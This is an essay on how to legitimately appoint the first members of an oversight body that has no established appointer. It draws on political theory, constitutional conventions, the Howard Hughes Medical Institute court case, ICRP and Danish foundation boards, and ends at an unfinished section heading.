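# How to appoint a legitimate oversight body when no existing authority can appoint it

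## Why the first appointment is hard, and what a good one must achieve

An oversight body, such as a press regulator or audit supervisor, has the power to examine, constrain or direct an organisation that it does not manage day to day. Most such bodies have an established way to get members, such as appointment by a minister, confirmation by a parliament or a membership vote, but some have to start without one. This happens if a company wants independent people to watch over it and no law gives anyone the job of choosing them. If the company draws up a list of distinguished people itself, they owe their seats to the company. If it asks a search firm or a university to choose, the company has still picked who does the choosing. Anthropic, an AI developer, was in this position when it chose the first members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

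A body's founding appointment is the choice of its first members, before it has its own rules or successors. This is hard because every appointment rule gives somebody the right to apply it, and that right comes either from an earlier rule or from nowhere. In an established system, this regress stops at a statute or constitution that few people still dispute, but a founding has no such accepted authority. Better rules, such as stricter qualifications or longer terms, do not help much because they leave open who had the right to impose them.

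A makeshift way of choosing the first members can also decide the outcome. In 1787 the French crown set up provincial assemblies in which commoners were to hold as many seats as the clergy and nobility together. But the crown postponed the elections, named half the members and let them choose the rest. The historian Georges Lefebvre counted 163 nobles or otherwise privileged people among the 341 who sat for the commoners.

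### Three answers from political theory

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described this problem for a whole state in *The Social Contract* (1762). People should make the laws they live under, but a crowd without institutions lacks the foresight to design any. It also lacks the public spirit to accept good ones, because that spirit comes from living under them. As Rousseau put it, "the effect would have to become the cause". He proposed a lawgiver who drafts the institutions and then holds no office under them. Lycurgus gave up his throne before he gave Sparta its laws, and many Greek towns brought in foreigners for the task. The lawgiver has "an authority that is no authority", because the draft binds nobody until the people have freely voted for it.

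Two parts of this carry over quite well to oversight bodies: the founder should take no seat, and someone else should ratify the result. The lawgiver's appeal to the gods carries over badly. He cannot use force, and the crowd will not follow his arguments, so he credits the gods with his own wisdom. A modern founder has at best a good reputation to use instead. Rousseau also offered a test of timing. Usurpers pick troubled moments, when public alarm lets them pass laws that people would refuse when calm. Founders often set up oversight bodies just after a scandal, so the warning applies to them too.

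Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a clergyman whose pamphlets shaped the opening of the French Revolution, distinguished the power to make a constitution from the powers that a constitution creates. The nation holds the first, which he called the constituent power. Legislatures and ministries are constituted powers, which exist only on terms the nation has set and cannot change those terms. When parts of a government disagree about the constitution, none of them can judge the dispute without circular reasoning. Sieyès wanted special representatives to settle such disputes, chosen only for that task and for a limited time. France's 40,000 parishes would elect deputies in groups of 20 to 30, and the provinces made up of these groups would send delegates to the capital. A special representative could also sit in the ordinary legislature, but only under a separate mandate.

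In late 1788 the finance minister, Jacques Necker, asked an assembly of notables how to compose the coming Estates-General, the national assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners. Necker expected the notables, nearly all of them privileged, to support giving the commoners as many seats as the other two orders combined, but they voted against it, 111 to 33. By Sieyès's reasoning, he should not have asked them at all, because their own standing was part of the dispute. A company's directors are in much the same position when they decide who may overrule them. But Sieyès could say that the nation was to be found in its parishes, whereas the people with a stake in a company's conduct are not already organized into anything similar.

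The political theorist Hannah Arendt, in *On Revolution* (1963), thought that Sieyès had chosen an unstable foundation, because the will of a multitude keeps changing and anyone strong enough can claim to speak for it, as Napoleon did. The American founders fared better, in Arendt's account, because the delegates who wrote the state constitutions came from districts, counties and townships that already governed themselves. James Madison wanted the federal constitution to draw its authority from existing lower bodies in the same way. If the federal convention had tried to abolish the states, it would have removed the source of its own right to act.

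Arendt argues more broadly that the act of founding can itself create authority. Every beginning is partly arbitrary, and looking for a higher source to make it less so is futile. In her account, the American republic held together because people had founded it deliberately and publicly, through mutual promises, and their successors remembered the founding and extended it through amendments. She contrasted such promises among equals with mere consent to a ruler. A body that companies, critics and employees found together by binding themselves to one another seems closer to a mutual promise, while one that a company designs and then asks others to accept seems closer to consent to a ruler.

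The argument works mainly in hindsight. By Arendt's account, the American founders would prove to be founders only if they succeeded, and nobody can know that on the day of the appointment. The advice about existing bodies is easier to use, but relying on an existing body means accepting whom it excludes. The townships and states whose authority backed the American constitution gave no vote to enslaved people and almost none to women.

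### Who gets to choose the choosers

Those exclusions raise what democratic theorists call the boundary problem, which is that a vote cannot settle who may vote. Gustaf Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives the example of Northern Ireland. A unionist and an Irish nationalist may both be sincere democrats, but the unionist would accept a referendum held there or across the United Kingdom, while the nationalist would regard either electorate as a gerrymander. The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democracy cannot define the group that decides, because democratic decisions presuppose such a group.

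The best-known reply is the all-affected principle. In its plain version, anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (discussed in Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Arrhenius shows its appeal with a hypothetical referendum. The United States wants to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere and lets its citizens choose between Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, and a site near the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it to Mexicans. The citizens choose the border site. If the existing electorate is the right one, nothing has gone wrong democratically, which is hard to believe.

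Whelan and the political scientist Robert Dahl objected that the all-affected principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius answers that they mistake an ideal for a decision method. A utilitarian can hold that actions should maximise well-being without calculating the consequences of each one. Similarly, a democrat can use the all-affected principle to judge practical arrangements that only approximate it.

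That answers the complaint about practicality. A more serious objection is that somebody has to decide who is affected, how much effect is enough and which interests count. People will dispute those decisions, so whoever makes them needs authority, and the regress starts again one step further back. A new oversight body faces an added difficulty, because the affected group depends on what the body will decide, which nobody knows yet. Arrhenius's distinction helps little here, because a founding appointment needs a decision method. Even the ideal is unsettled, and Arrhenius later described the criteria for membership as surprisingly difficult to determine. Critics can still use the principle to show that a selection process left out people who bear the risks, but it cannot determine the full list of people entitled to take part.

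### What kind of legitimacy a new body can have

If no procedure can authorise itself, a body might still deserve respect on some other ground. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) develops this idea for organisations such as the World Trade Organization, which make consequential rules although no global electorate chooses them. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. For an oversight body, the right in question is narrower, a right to have its decisions respected. A body can have one kind of legitimacy without the other, since people may distrust a carefully chosen panel or approve of one that rarely challenges those it oversees.

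When a body is legitimate in the normative sense, people have reasons to comply even when they dislike a particular decision. A club member who agreed to the rules, for example, has a reason to follow even those that seem silly. An oversight body badly needs this kind of legitimacy, because a company that accepts only the findings it agrees with is not really being overseen.

Belief in a body's right to act is harder to plan for, because different audiences may apply different standards. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that what counts as legitimate emerges from the interaction between the communities that must accept an institution's authority and the wider norms of their society. He does not start from democratic legitimacy because he thinks that would prejudge the answer. A founder who follows him would first ask whose acceptance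 the body needs. Buchanan and Keohane instead want a public standard that people with different moral views can share. A founder probably needs both acceptance and such a standard, since the relevant audiences could be wrong to accept the body.

Legitimacy can come from who takes part, from fair procedure or from good results; political scientists often call these input, throughput and output legitimacy. A new body has no results and no record of treating people fairly, so at first its legitimacy depends almost entirely on who took part in founding it and how openly they did it.

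Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that the consent of states is enough. Many states abuse their own citizens, and when such a state consents "there is no legitimacy to transfer". The same reasoning applies to an appointment: a company with no right to choose its own judges cannot give its appointees a right that it lacks. Even the consent of democratic states falls short, partly because a weak state that would suffer badly outside the World Trade Organization does not join it freely. Buchanan and Keohane keep such consent as a strong presumptive requirement and add three others:

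- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- Comparative benefit: it provides something valuable that no feasible and acceptable alternative would provide significantly better.
- Integrity: its conduct does not depart grossly from its own procedures and stated goals.

An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. A serious failure on one need not disqualify it if the alternatives are bad. An institution can lose legitimacy because of who its members are. Buchanan and Keohane cite the United Nations Commission on Human Rights, which had lost its credibility because notorious human rights abusers sat on it. Libya chaired it in 2003.

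They add a requirement about information, because outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets the other three. Accountability, in their analysis, needs standards, information about performance and someone able to penalize failure. An institution can also be accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank, for example, was highly accountable, but to its largest donors. Outsiders therefore need enough information to contest who holds the institution to account and by what standards. They may struggle to prove that a body broke its own rules, but they can easily see when it refuses to answer questions, and persistent refusal creates a presumption that the body is illegitimate.

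An unelected body could meet many of these criteria, but they fit a private oversight body imperfectly. Such a body has nothing equivalent to the ongoing consent of democratic states unless a legislature or public regulator endorses it. Comparative benefit may also count against it wherever a public authority could feasibly appoint the overseers instead. And the criteria mostly measure conduct over time, so the first members can start with only something like provisional legitimacy.

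### Independence, capture and five tests

Formal independence is written into law or a charter, through provisions such as fixed terms and limits on removal. Actual independence is how far a body decides against the wishes of those who appointed it, fund it or are overseen by it. Researchers who study regulators measure the two separately, because a body with strong formal protections can still make timid decisions. Capture happens when a body comes to serve the party it oversees, or some other single interest. This can happen without bribery, since members who rely on a company for their information, pay and next term may drift towards its view without noticing.

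Founders have four main ways of selecting members, and each requires somebody to make a prior choice. On a self-perpetuating board, sitting members choose new ones, so somebody has to choose the first group, which shapes all the later ones. A nominating committee selects or proposes members but doesn't do the oversight itself, and somebody has to choose the committee. Sortition selects members by lot, often with adjustments so that the group resembles a population, and somebody has to define that population. Stakeholder appointment lets named groups, such as companies, workers or civil society, fill particular seats, and somebody has to name the groups.

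None of these ends the regress, so it makes more sense to ask how much control the convener (the person or institution that starts the process) keeps over the result. Five questions reveal most of that control.

1. Who chose the first members? The answer should include who chose the choosers, as far back as the chain goes.
2. By what published rule? Outsiders can hold a convener to a rule they read beforehand. A rule that appears afterwards may only describe what the convener wanted to do anyway.
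3. Who can remove a member, and on what grounds? An overseer whom the company can dismiss at will has reason to be careful about annoying it.
4. Who pays? Both the source of the money and the power to cut it off matter, for staff and investigations as well as salaries.
5. Who can change the rules? This includes any override clause, a provision that lets investors, founders or others remove the overseers or dissolve the body, however well the founders answered the other four questions.

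## Who may convene the body, and what constitutional conventions show

The answers to all five questions depend on the convener, who decides who the selectors will be, writes the first rules and usually pays the first bills. The realistic candidates are the organisation to be overseen, a government, a group of states, a court and a professional congress. Each has something a new body needs, but also its own interest in how the body turns out.

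### What each convener lends and what it taints

The organisation to be overseen can convene the body fastest. It can open its files, pay for staff and write a duty to obey the overseers into its own charter, none of which an outsider without legal powers can do. But its choice of overseers is not independent, and even if it chooses well, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it chose people for its own convenience.

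A government can give the body powers to demand documents and punish refusal, and an elected government also brings some public mandate. But officeholders may shape the new institution to suit themselves. Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009), in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, looked for this in several hundred national constitutions by counting how many of 21 legislative powers each contained. Constitutions made in processes the executive dominated contained 30% of those powers on average, compared with 37% for those made by a sitting legislature and 38% for those made by a specially elected assembly.

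So kings and presidents seem to have served their own interests. Legislatures did so no more than special assemblies did, which weakens the case for Sieyès's wish to keep constituted bodies out of constitution-making. One explanation Ginsburg and colleagues offer is that members of a special assembly expect to sit in the next legislature. If that is right, a founder who excludes current directors but lets people who hope to become overseers write the rules may gain little.

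When several states convene a body together, none of them can easily treat it as its own, which helps if the company it oversees works across borders. But each state will want a say over the members, and others can exploit their disagreements. A professional congress brings expertise and standing among the people whose cooperation the body will need, but experts often earn their living from the activity being overseen. In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed safety rules for recombinant DNA, a technique that many of them were waiting to use in their own laboratories.

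A court is the most impartial of the five and has the force of law behind it, but it is also the least available, because it can act only when somebody brings a case that it can decide under existing law.

### Upstream and downstream limits

Constitutional conventions are the best-documented attempts to create an authority where the old one has failed or lost its standing. The political theorist Jon Elster points out in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995) that an assembly rarely creates itself and usually has two creators: whoever decides that it should meet, and whoever selects the delegates. Later writers on the subject have widely adopted this distinction. In 1789 the French king called the assembly and the three estates selected the delegates. Both creators may try to bind the assembly before it starts work, and Elster calls such constraints upstream limits.

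Downstream limits come from whoever must ratify the result. Framers have reason not to propose what they know the ratifier will refuse. For example, Louis XVI claimed a veto over the new French constitution, and he was certain to use it unless the constitution gave him a veto over laws.

Elster qualifies the distinction in two ways. The upstream authority typically decides who will ratify, so a convener can constrain the assembly both upstream and downstream. Assemblies also often ignore upstream constraints. The French deputies ignored their constituents' instructions on the royal veto and on whether to vote by head or by estate. As Elster puts it, "a constraint that can be ignored is no constraint". He thinks such disobedience was to be expected in 1787 and 1789, because nobody would have called an assembly if the old regime had been working, so the delegates had little reason to respect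 its orders. In a later chapter, he remarks that constituent assemblies believe themselves omnipotent once they exist.

This also applies to oversight bodies, but the old regimes in these cases were bankrupt, defeated or discredited. A company that sets up its own overseers is often in good health, and it keeps the money, the staff and the information. The constitutional assemblies broke free of the people who convened them, but a company's overseers are more likely to remain under its control.

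### Five constitution-making processes

The Continental Congress convened the Philadelphia convention of 1787, and state legislatures chose the delegates, except in South Carolina, where the legislature left the choice to the governor. The delegates' mandate was to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation, the existing agreement among the states. Delaware's delegates also had an instruction, which they had requested themselves, to insist on equal votes for every state. Elster counts three points on which the convention broke with Congress: it wrote a new constitution, sent the text to special state conventions instead of the legislatures, and required the approval of nine states instead of all thirteen, as the old rule had.

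The ninth state ratified in June 1788. Having state conventions ratify the text instead of the state legislatures did much to make up for the missing mandate, since the legislatures stood to lose power under it and were poorly placed to judge it. The change was also self-serving, because the framers made their own work easier to ratify. Still, the ratifiers exercised independent judgment. Opponents used the state debates to extract a promise of amendments, and the Bill of Rights followed.

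**West Germany, 1948 to 1949.** The three Western occupying powers convened the assembly, and the legislatures of the German states chose its members in proportion to population. The powers wanted a decentralised state and a referendum, and they reserved the right to approve the text. The Communist takeover in Prague in February 1948 gave the German delegates a good argument against both demands: a referendum would give Communist propaganda an opening, and a weak central government would be vulnerable. The delegates won ratification by state legislatures instead and softened some of the decentralising instructions, partly by playing on divisions among the Allies. The resulting Basic Law is still in force, even though occupying powers convened the assembly and there was no popular vote, so a convener of doubtful legitimacy does not always doom the result.

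**South Africa, 1993 to 1996.** The outgoing white government feared an elected majority would write whatever constitution it liked, and the African National Congress (ANC) denied that unelected negotiators had any right to write a permanent one. As a compromise, negotiators from 26 parties and other groups agreed in 1993 on an interim constitution with 34 principles that the final text had to respect. After the election of April 1994, the 490 members of the two new houses of parliament sat together as a constitutional assembly. Adopting the final text required a two-thirds majority, which the ANC alone did not have. A new Constitutional Court then had to certify that the text complied with the principles.

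In September 1996 the court refused to certify the text. One of its objections was that parliament could too easily remove the Public Protector and the Auditor-General, two of the country's main oversight officials. The assembly revised the text, the court certified it in December, and it has been in force since February 1997. The upstream limit held because a third party could enforce it. The negotiators no longer had to rely on their own weak authority, and the assembly could still decide everything the principles left open. The regress remained, because the same negotiated text had created the court, but all the main parties had accepted the court before they knew how it would rule.

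**Iceland, 2010 to 2013.** After the banking collapse of 2008, Iceland's parliament called an election for an advisory constitutional assembly. In November 2010, a little over a third of voters turned out and chose 25 members from more than 500 candidates. In January 2011, the Supreme Court annulled the election over procedural flaws such as numbered ballot papers and inadequate voting booths. Parliament then appointed the winners to a council with much the same task instead of rerunning the election. One winner declined, and the runner-up took the seat.

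The council delivered a complete draft in July 2011. In an advisory referendum in October 2012, about two-thirds of those voting wanted it as the basis for a new constitution. Parliament did not vote on the bill before the 2013 election, and the old constitution stayed in force. The council's appointment let opponents complain that its members now owed their seats to a parliamentary majority. But the procedure for adopting the draft probably did more harm, because the final decision lay with parliament, whose own powers were at stake and which had never promised to decide by any date.

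After mass protests in Chile, the parties in Congress agreed in November 2019 to hold a referendum, and in October 2020 about 78% voted for a new constitution. Voters then elected a convention of 155 members, with rules for gender balance and 17 seats for indigenous peoples. Each article needed the support of two-thirds of the convention. The right had won fewer than a third of the seats, so it could not block any article. In September 2022 voters rejected the draft by 62% to 38%.

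Congress tried again, this time setting tighter limits in advance. It fixed 12 principles and appointed 24 experts to write a first draft, which a newly elected council could amend. This time the right had enough seats to pass articles alone, and in December 2023 voters rejected that text too, by about 56% to 44%. Neither drafting majority needed its opponents' votes, and neither anticipated what voters would accept. In the first attempt, a change in voting rules may be part of the reason. Voting was voluntary when Chileans elected the convention, and fewer than half took part, but it was compulsory in the referendum on the draft, where turnout was about 86%. Many of the people who judged the text had therefore not helped choose the convention that wrote it.

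### What the statistics add

Five well-known cases can support almost any conclusion, so the pattern needs to be checked against a larger sample. *When Talk Trumps Text* (Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi 2015) covers the 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. It divides each process into drafting, debate and ratification, and codes each stage as decreed by an elite, open to broad public influence, or something in between, for a total score from 0 to 6. The drafting stage includes the selection of the drafters, so it comes closest to what a convener controls.

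The main outcome was the Polity score, which rates regimes from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic). Each extra point of openness was associated with 1.2 more Polity points over the first three years and 1.7 more over the next three, after controlling for earlier democracy, income, population, ethnic division, foreign aid and several other factors. When the three stages were entered separately, drafting had the strongest association with the score. Moving from decreed to open drafting was associated with 2.2 more points at first and 3.2 more later. Openness in debate and ratification had no statistically significant effect on the Polity score, though ratification had a significant effect on a second index of democracy in one period. Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that a referendum at the end is unlikely to repair the "original sin" of a closed start.

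That contradicts Elster, who had argued that ratification by citizens after a national debate matters more than their input into the draft. He compares the ideal process to an hourglass, with public hearings at the start, a narrow stage of private drafting in the middle, where delegates can bargain without playing to an audience, and public ratification at the end. The two views conflict less if "drafting" means choosing the drafters, since an elected assembly can still draft in private.

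This evidence is limited, because only 17 constitutions had open drafting and gaps in the data cut the regressions to 78 cases or fewer. A more serious problem is that an open process may result from democratisation rather than cause it. Greece in 1975 is one of the two showcase examples, with a gain of 12.6 points, but its military regime had collapsed in 1974, before drafting began. More generally, Ginsburg and colleagues point out that elites may privately agree to democratise and then choose an open process, so that both the process and the outcome reflect the earlier deal.

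Eisenstadt and colleagues tried to get around this by using major strikes in the preceding three years to predict how open a constitution-making process would be, then relating that predicted openness to later democracy. The method works only if strikes affect democracy solely through that process. That is hard to believe, because a general strike can by itself bring down a government or force an election.

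Later work focuses less on how many people take part than on which groups do. Eisenstadt and Maboudi (2019), in *Being There Is Half the Battle*, note that the three most widely participatory processes up to then, in Iceland, Egypt and Chile (an earlier attempt that ended in 2016), all failed. Thousands of people had sent in views, but that did not commit the groups able to block the result. *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) reaches a compatible conclusion from constitutions adopted under democracy between 1900 and 2015. It compares changes in countries before and after adoption with changes elsewhere, which removes fixed differences between countries. Inclusive agreements among political forces went with stronger limits on executive power and better-protected civil liberties, as its theory predicted. The theory also predicts a larger effect in the early years, while the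 balance of power that produced the agreement still holds. The design cannot rule out that some other change, arriving at the same time as the constitution, explains the results.

Taking part in making a constitution does not reliably lead people to support it either. Ginsburg and colleagues cite the political scientist Devra Moehler, who studied Uganda's highly participatory process and found that citizens who took part were no more likely to support the constitution than those who did not. Support depended more on what people thought of the ruling movement and on the opinions of elites.

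Survival is another way to measure success. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) reports that only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years. The publisher's summary gives nine, which looks like a misprint. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), an I-CONnect post by one of the book's authors, reports that the risk of replacement rises to a peak of roughly 27 per 1,000 at age fifteen and falls to about 20 per 1,000 by age fifty. If those are yearly risks, at least 78% of constitutions should survive nine years and about 59% should survive nineteen, so even the longer figure does not fit perfectly. Because the risk peaks at fifteen years, a founder can infer little from a few quiet years about whether an institution will last.

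*The Endurance of National Constitutions* lists three features that help a constitution last: flexibility, specificity and inclusion. Constitutions adopted through a referendum or an elected assembly also tended to last longer, at least in democracies. The American constitution, the oldest in force, fits this pattern poorly. Ginsburg and Melton, who co-wrote the book, applied the same tests to it in a paper covered in The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). They described it as the work of "a small group of men who ignored their mandate", short on detail and exceedingly hard to change.

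These correlations don't show that a given country would have done better with another process, because countries choose their processes for reasons that also affect the outcome. A constitution may also last because it doesn't threaten anyone in power, so its survival doesn't show that it works well. All the cases are states, whose citizens live under the constitution whether or not they took part in making it, whereas an oversight body's public is scattered and may never notice that the body exists. The evidence gives a founder moderate reason to involve, from the earliest stage, the groups that could later block the body, but it doesn't show how much this would help.

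### When a court has to choose

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American research charity, was left with no one who had the right to appoint its trustee. The industrialist Howard Hughes founded it in Delaware in 1953 and gave it all the stock of Hughes Aircraft Company. Its charter placed it under a trustee, with successors to be named by the first trustee or chosen by a method he set. Hughes made himself the sole trustee and never settled the succession. By 1982 the aircraft company had 64,300 employees and sales of $4.4 billion, so whoever controlled the charity controlled one of the country's largest defence contractors.

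An executive committee ran the charity for Hughes. In 1968, without telling him, it adopted bylaws that let it name his successor as trustee if he failed to. Hughes was furious when he found out, and in 1970 he had the bylaws revoked and forced two of the committee's three members to resign. New bylaws in 1971 nevertheless contained a similar provision. Hughes died in 1976. Two years later, Delaware's attorney general and the administrator of the Hughes estate, William Lummis, asked a court to name a successor, and the committee responded by amending the charter to abolish the office of trustee.

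So several parties claimed a right that nobody had clearly given them. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), Lummis argued that he had succeeded Hughes as trustee. The court dismissed him from the case because only the attorney general could sue to enforce a charitable trust. The committee relied on the sentence in the bylaws and, if that failed, on being the only governing body left.

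In *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, Judge Grover Brown rejected both of the committee's arguments (Brown, 1984). He found on the evidence that Hughes had never adopted the sentence. He also agreed with the attorney general that the committee's fallback argument amounted to saying that when a principal dies, the agent becomes the principal. Hughes had delegated the management of the institute but kept control of it, including the right to decide who would control it next. The committee was therefore only a caretaker, and its amendment was void. The same reasoning would apply to an interim oversight board that tried to make itself permanent.

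That left the court to choose, which Brown plainly disliked. He thought it presumptuous to hand the institute to one person, so he decided to name several. He said he would consider Lummis, both current members of the committee, and four prominent outsiders whom the committee had already planned to add. Later in 1984, according to the institute, the court appointed eight trustees for life. George Thorn, one of the two committee members who had just lost the case, became their chairman.

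The court could do this because existing law gave it the authority. Hughes had chosen to set up a charity under Delaware law, which gave the public an interest in charities and let the attorney general enforce it. But the judge had no expertise in medical research and needed others to suggest names, and the people who could do so were the parties to the dispute. A founder who plans to ask a court or another neutral outsider for help should expect the same problem and arrange for nominations from people with no stake in the outcome. The arrangement was temporary in one respect, since HHMI now elects its trustees to five-year terms.

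### What the convener should give up, publish and submit

A company or government that wants its new overseers taken seriously should first leave the choice of members to selectors it cannot dismiss. It should also give up any power to remove members for their decisions. It can still reasonably decide that the body will exist, what it will examine and roughly what skills it needs. Rousseau's rule that the drafter should hold no office also seems sensible, though it is a modest safeguard. Thailand kept the drafters of its 1997 constitution out of office for a period, but corruption returned before a coup ended the constitution in 2006.

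The convener should publish the limits it sets on the body before anyone knows who will benefit from them. South Africa's 34 principles are the best model because they set out in advance what the assembly could not do and left the rest open. A company could publish a similar list covering access to information, confidentiality, the budget and the grounds for removal, together with the selection rule and the names of the selectors. The company could use such a list to protect itself from its overseers, so someone else should interpret it and have the power to send back any draft that violates it.

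Later approval needs the most care, because the drafts in both Iceland and Chile failed at that stage. The ratifier should be neither the convener nor the new members, and it should include the groups whose refusal would stop the body from working in practice. It also needs a deadline and a stated consequence if it refuses or doesn't decide. Iceland's draft failed because the ratifier didn't act. A company that doesn't want overseers can also stall, so the founding document should make delay a disadvantage to the company, for instance by letting the first members keep their full powers until the ratifier has decided.

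## Letting members choose their successors

A self-perpetuating board, such as the one the Howard Hughes Medical Institute now has, needs an outside appointer only once. This suits a founder who can find nobody with an accepted right to appoint and does not want to repeat the search every few years. But if the first choice is bad, there is no later appointer to correct it.

### From the founding choice to the next vacancy

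The founder, or selectors the founder has named, choose the first members, and the charter fixes the number of seats and the length of terms. When a term ends or a member resigns, the remaining members decide which skills the body lacks and look for candidates, sometimes through a search firm or a public call for names. They check the candidates for conflicts of interest and then vote. A member who wants another term usually needs the votes of these same colleagues, and so has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

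Defenders of the procedure usually point out that it leaves no outside appointer to capture. A company cannot get friendlier overseers by lobbying a minister, and a new government cannot replace the board. But the company can still influence the members directly through the information and money it supplies.

Continuity matters too, because it takes years to learn how a complicated organisation works and what to ask it for. Members can also look for successors who care about the body's purpose. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) note that directors of Danish foundations often describe their job in the terms of the founder's charter. They suggest that feeling they stand in for the founder motivates these directors, who get no bonus and have little fear of dismissal. But sitting members judge commitment by their own reading of the purpose, so a candidate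 who reads it differently may look uncommitted to them.

### How a split board becomes unanimous

Suppose five trustees split 3 to 2 over a lasting disagreement, such as how hard to press the company. Whenever a seat opens, the remaining four fill it by majority vote, and each votes for someone who shares their own view. If one of the two minority trustees leaves, the majority wins the vote 3 to 1 and the board becomes 4 to 1. When the last minority trustee leaves, it becomes 5 to 0. After that, no vacancy can bring the minority view back, because nobody on the board will vote for a candidate who holds it.

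If the first trustee to leave a five-member board split 3 to 2 is from the majority, the remaining four are tied and the tie-break rule decides who fills the seat. If the chair has a casting vote, the chair's side wins the seat. A minority that holds the chair therefore gains a 3 to 2 majority.

If each trustee is equally likely to be the next to leave and a coin toss settles ties, the first vacancy has a 40% chance of turning a 3 to 2 board into a 4 to 1 board, a 30% chance of leaving the split unchanged and a 30% chance of reversing it. A side with four seats will eventually take the fifth, because it keeps its majority whoever leaves. So if *p* is the chance that the original majority ends up with every seat, *p* = 0.4 + 0.3*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), which gives 70%. The original minority takes every seat the other 30% of the time. Reaching unanimity takes an average of 7.5 vacancies, with 2.5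 until one side has four seats and 5 more until the last dissenter leaves.

Real trustees change their minds and don't always vote for allies, so a real board will probably drift more slowly than the one in the model. But the drift in the model doesn't require bad faith, because each trustee could sincerely be voting for the candidate they think has better judgment.

Changing the rule for filling seats helps in some situations and not in others:

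| Rule | A minority trustee leaves, 3 to 1 remain | A majority trustee leaves, 2 to 2 remain |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of those remaining | Majority fills the seat | Tie-break decides |
| Two-thirds of those remaining | Majority fills the seat | Each side needs a vote from the other |
| Four votes | Majority needs the dissenter's vote | All four must agree |
| Outside body fills the two minority seats, simple majority fills the rest | Outside body fills the seat | Tie-break decides |

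A two-thirds rule doesn't protect a lone dissenter among four remaining members, because the other three can meet it on their own. Requiring all four votes gives the dissenter a veto, but the majority can then leave the seat empty and run the board 3 to 1, so the charter also needs a deadline after which somebody else fills the seat.

An outside body that fills two of the five seats can keep a dissenting voice on the board if it wants one, but those two members can't change the outcome of a vote when the other three agree. If the outside body fills three seats, it controls the board, and the founder again has to explain what gives that body the right to appoint members.

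Term limits can speed up the drift. If the five trustees serve single terms that end in successive years, and the majority wins ties, both minority trustees will be gone within five years and the board will be unanimous. Term limits are still worth having, because they stop one person from dominating a board for decades and let outsiders know in advance when to watch. But they don't protect a minority unless someone outside the majority has a say in choosing replacements.

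### A scientific commission that elects itself

In 1928 an international congress of radiologists in Stockholm set up a committee to recommend protection against X-rays and radium. It became the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) in 1950. No treaty gave it power, but the International Atomic Energy Agency, the European Union and many governments base their radiation safety standards and rules largely on its recommendations.

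According to ICRP (2025), its governing body, the Main Commission, elects its own successors for each term. For the 2025 to 2029 term, eight of the thirteen members, including the chair and vice-chair, stayed on from the previous term. The thirteen come from ten countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America. Radiologists founded the commission but have long had no say over its membership. An earlier ICRP constitution let the commission select its members and required the chair only to inform the International Society of Radiology of changes.

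ICRP shows that a professional congress can start a self-perpetuating body that governments still listen to nearly a century later. It helps that ICRP only makes recommendations. A government that disagrees with a proposed dose limit can set a different one, and scientists can check the published reasoning. Because governments decide case by case whether to accept its work, it matters less who chose the members. This model would work well for a body that advises many companies, but less well for one whose orders a single company must obey.

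A similar commission, ICNIRP, covers non-ionising radiation, such as that from mobile phones. It also elects its own members, but according to its *Commission 2020-2024*, it first invites nominations from national radiation protection authorities and an international association of radiation protection societies. The members keep the final vote, but outsiders can put forward candidates whom the members would not have considered.

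### Danish foundations and the companies they own

The best statistics on self-perpetuating boards come from Denmark, where industrial foundations control about a quarter of the 100 largest companies, including Maersk and Novo Nordisk. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in a business. An entrepreneur typically donates the stake late in life, irrevocably, and names the foundation's first board, which then generally elects its own members. Directors receive fixed fees. A state regulator checks that they follow the law and the charter but cannot intervene in business decisions. It can replace directors only for gross violations, and Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case.

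Standard economic theory predicts that companies under such boards will perform badly, but they are about as profitable as others and last longer. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies. This comparison is biased towards foundation-owned companies, because a typical founder sets up a foundation only after about 30 years in business, when many weaker companies have already failed. It is fairer to compare only companies that reached age 30. Of those, 30% of the foundation-owned ones had disappeared by age 60, compared with 80% of the rest.

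Even the fairer figure should be discounted somewhat. Thomsen and colleagues counted a company that disappeared in a merger or takeover as not surviving, and foundation charters often require the foundation to keep majority ownership, so part of the gap follows from the definition. In a separate analysis of closures and mergers, foundation-owned companies did not differ significantly from family-owned ones. Founders of stable companies may also be more likely to choose a foundation. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019), a later correction, disclosed that nine industrial foundations had helped fund the research project.

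The larger problem is that survival doesn't measure a board's independence. Danish foundation boards own their companies, and their main task is usually to keep those companies going. An oversight body may have to stop a profitable product or force a disclosure that damages the company. A board that approved everything the managers proposed could have an excellent survival record. Measuring independence would require counting how often the directors decided against the managers' wishes, and the survival data don't include that.

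Hansmann and Thomsen compared 110 foundations, scoring each on features meant to keep its board focused on the company's performance and at some distance from the company's managers. Companies whose foundations scored higher tended to be more profitable. Distance may have helped directors resist the managers, or directors in such foundations may have identified more strongly with the founder, but the data are not enough to tell which. Still, it seems that boards that choose their own members can work much better or worse depending on how the charter separates them from the people they oversee.

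A foundation can also last without choosing its own members. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882.

### The Hershey Trust and the attorney general

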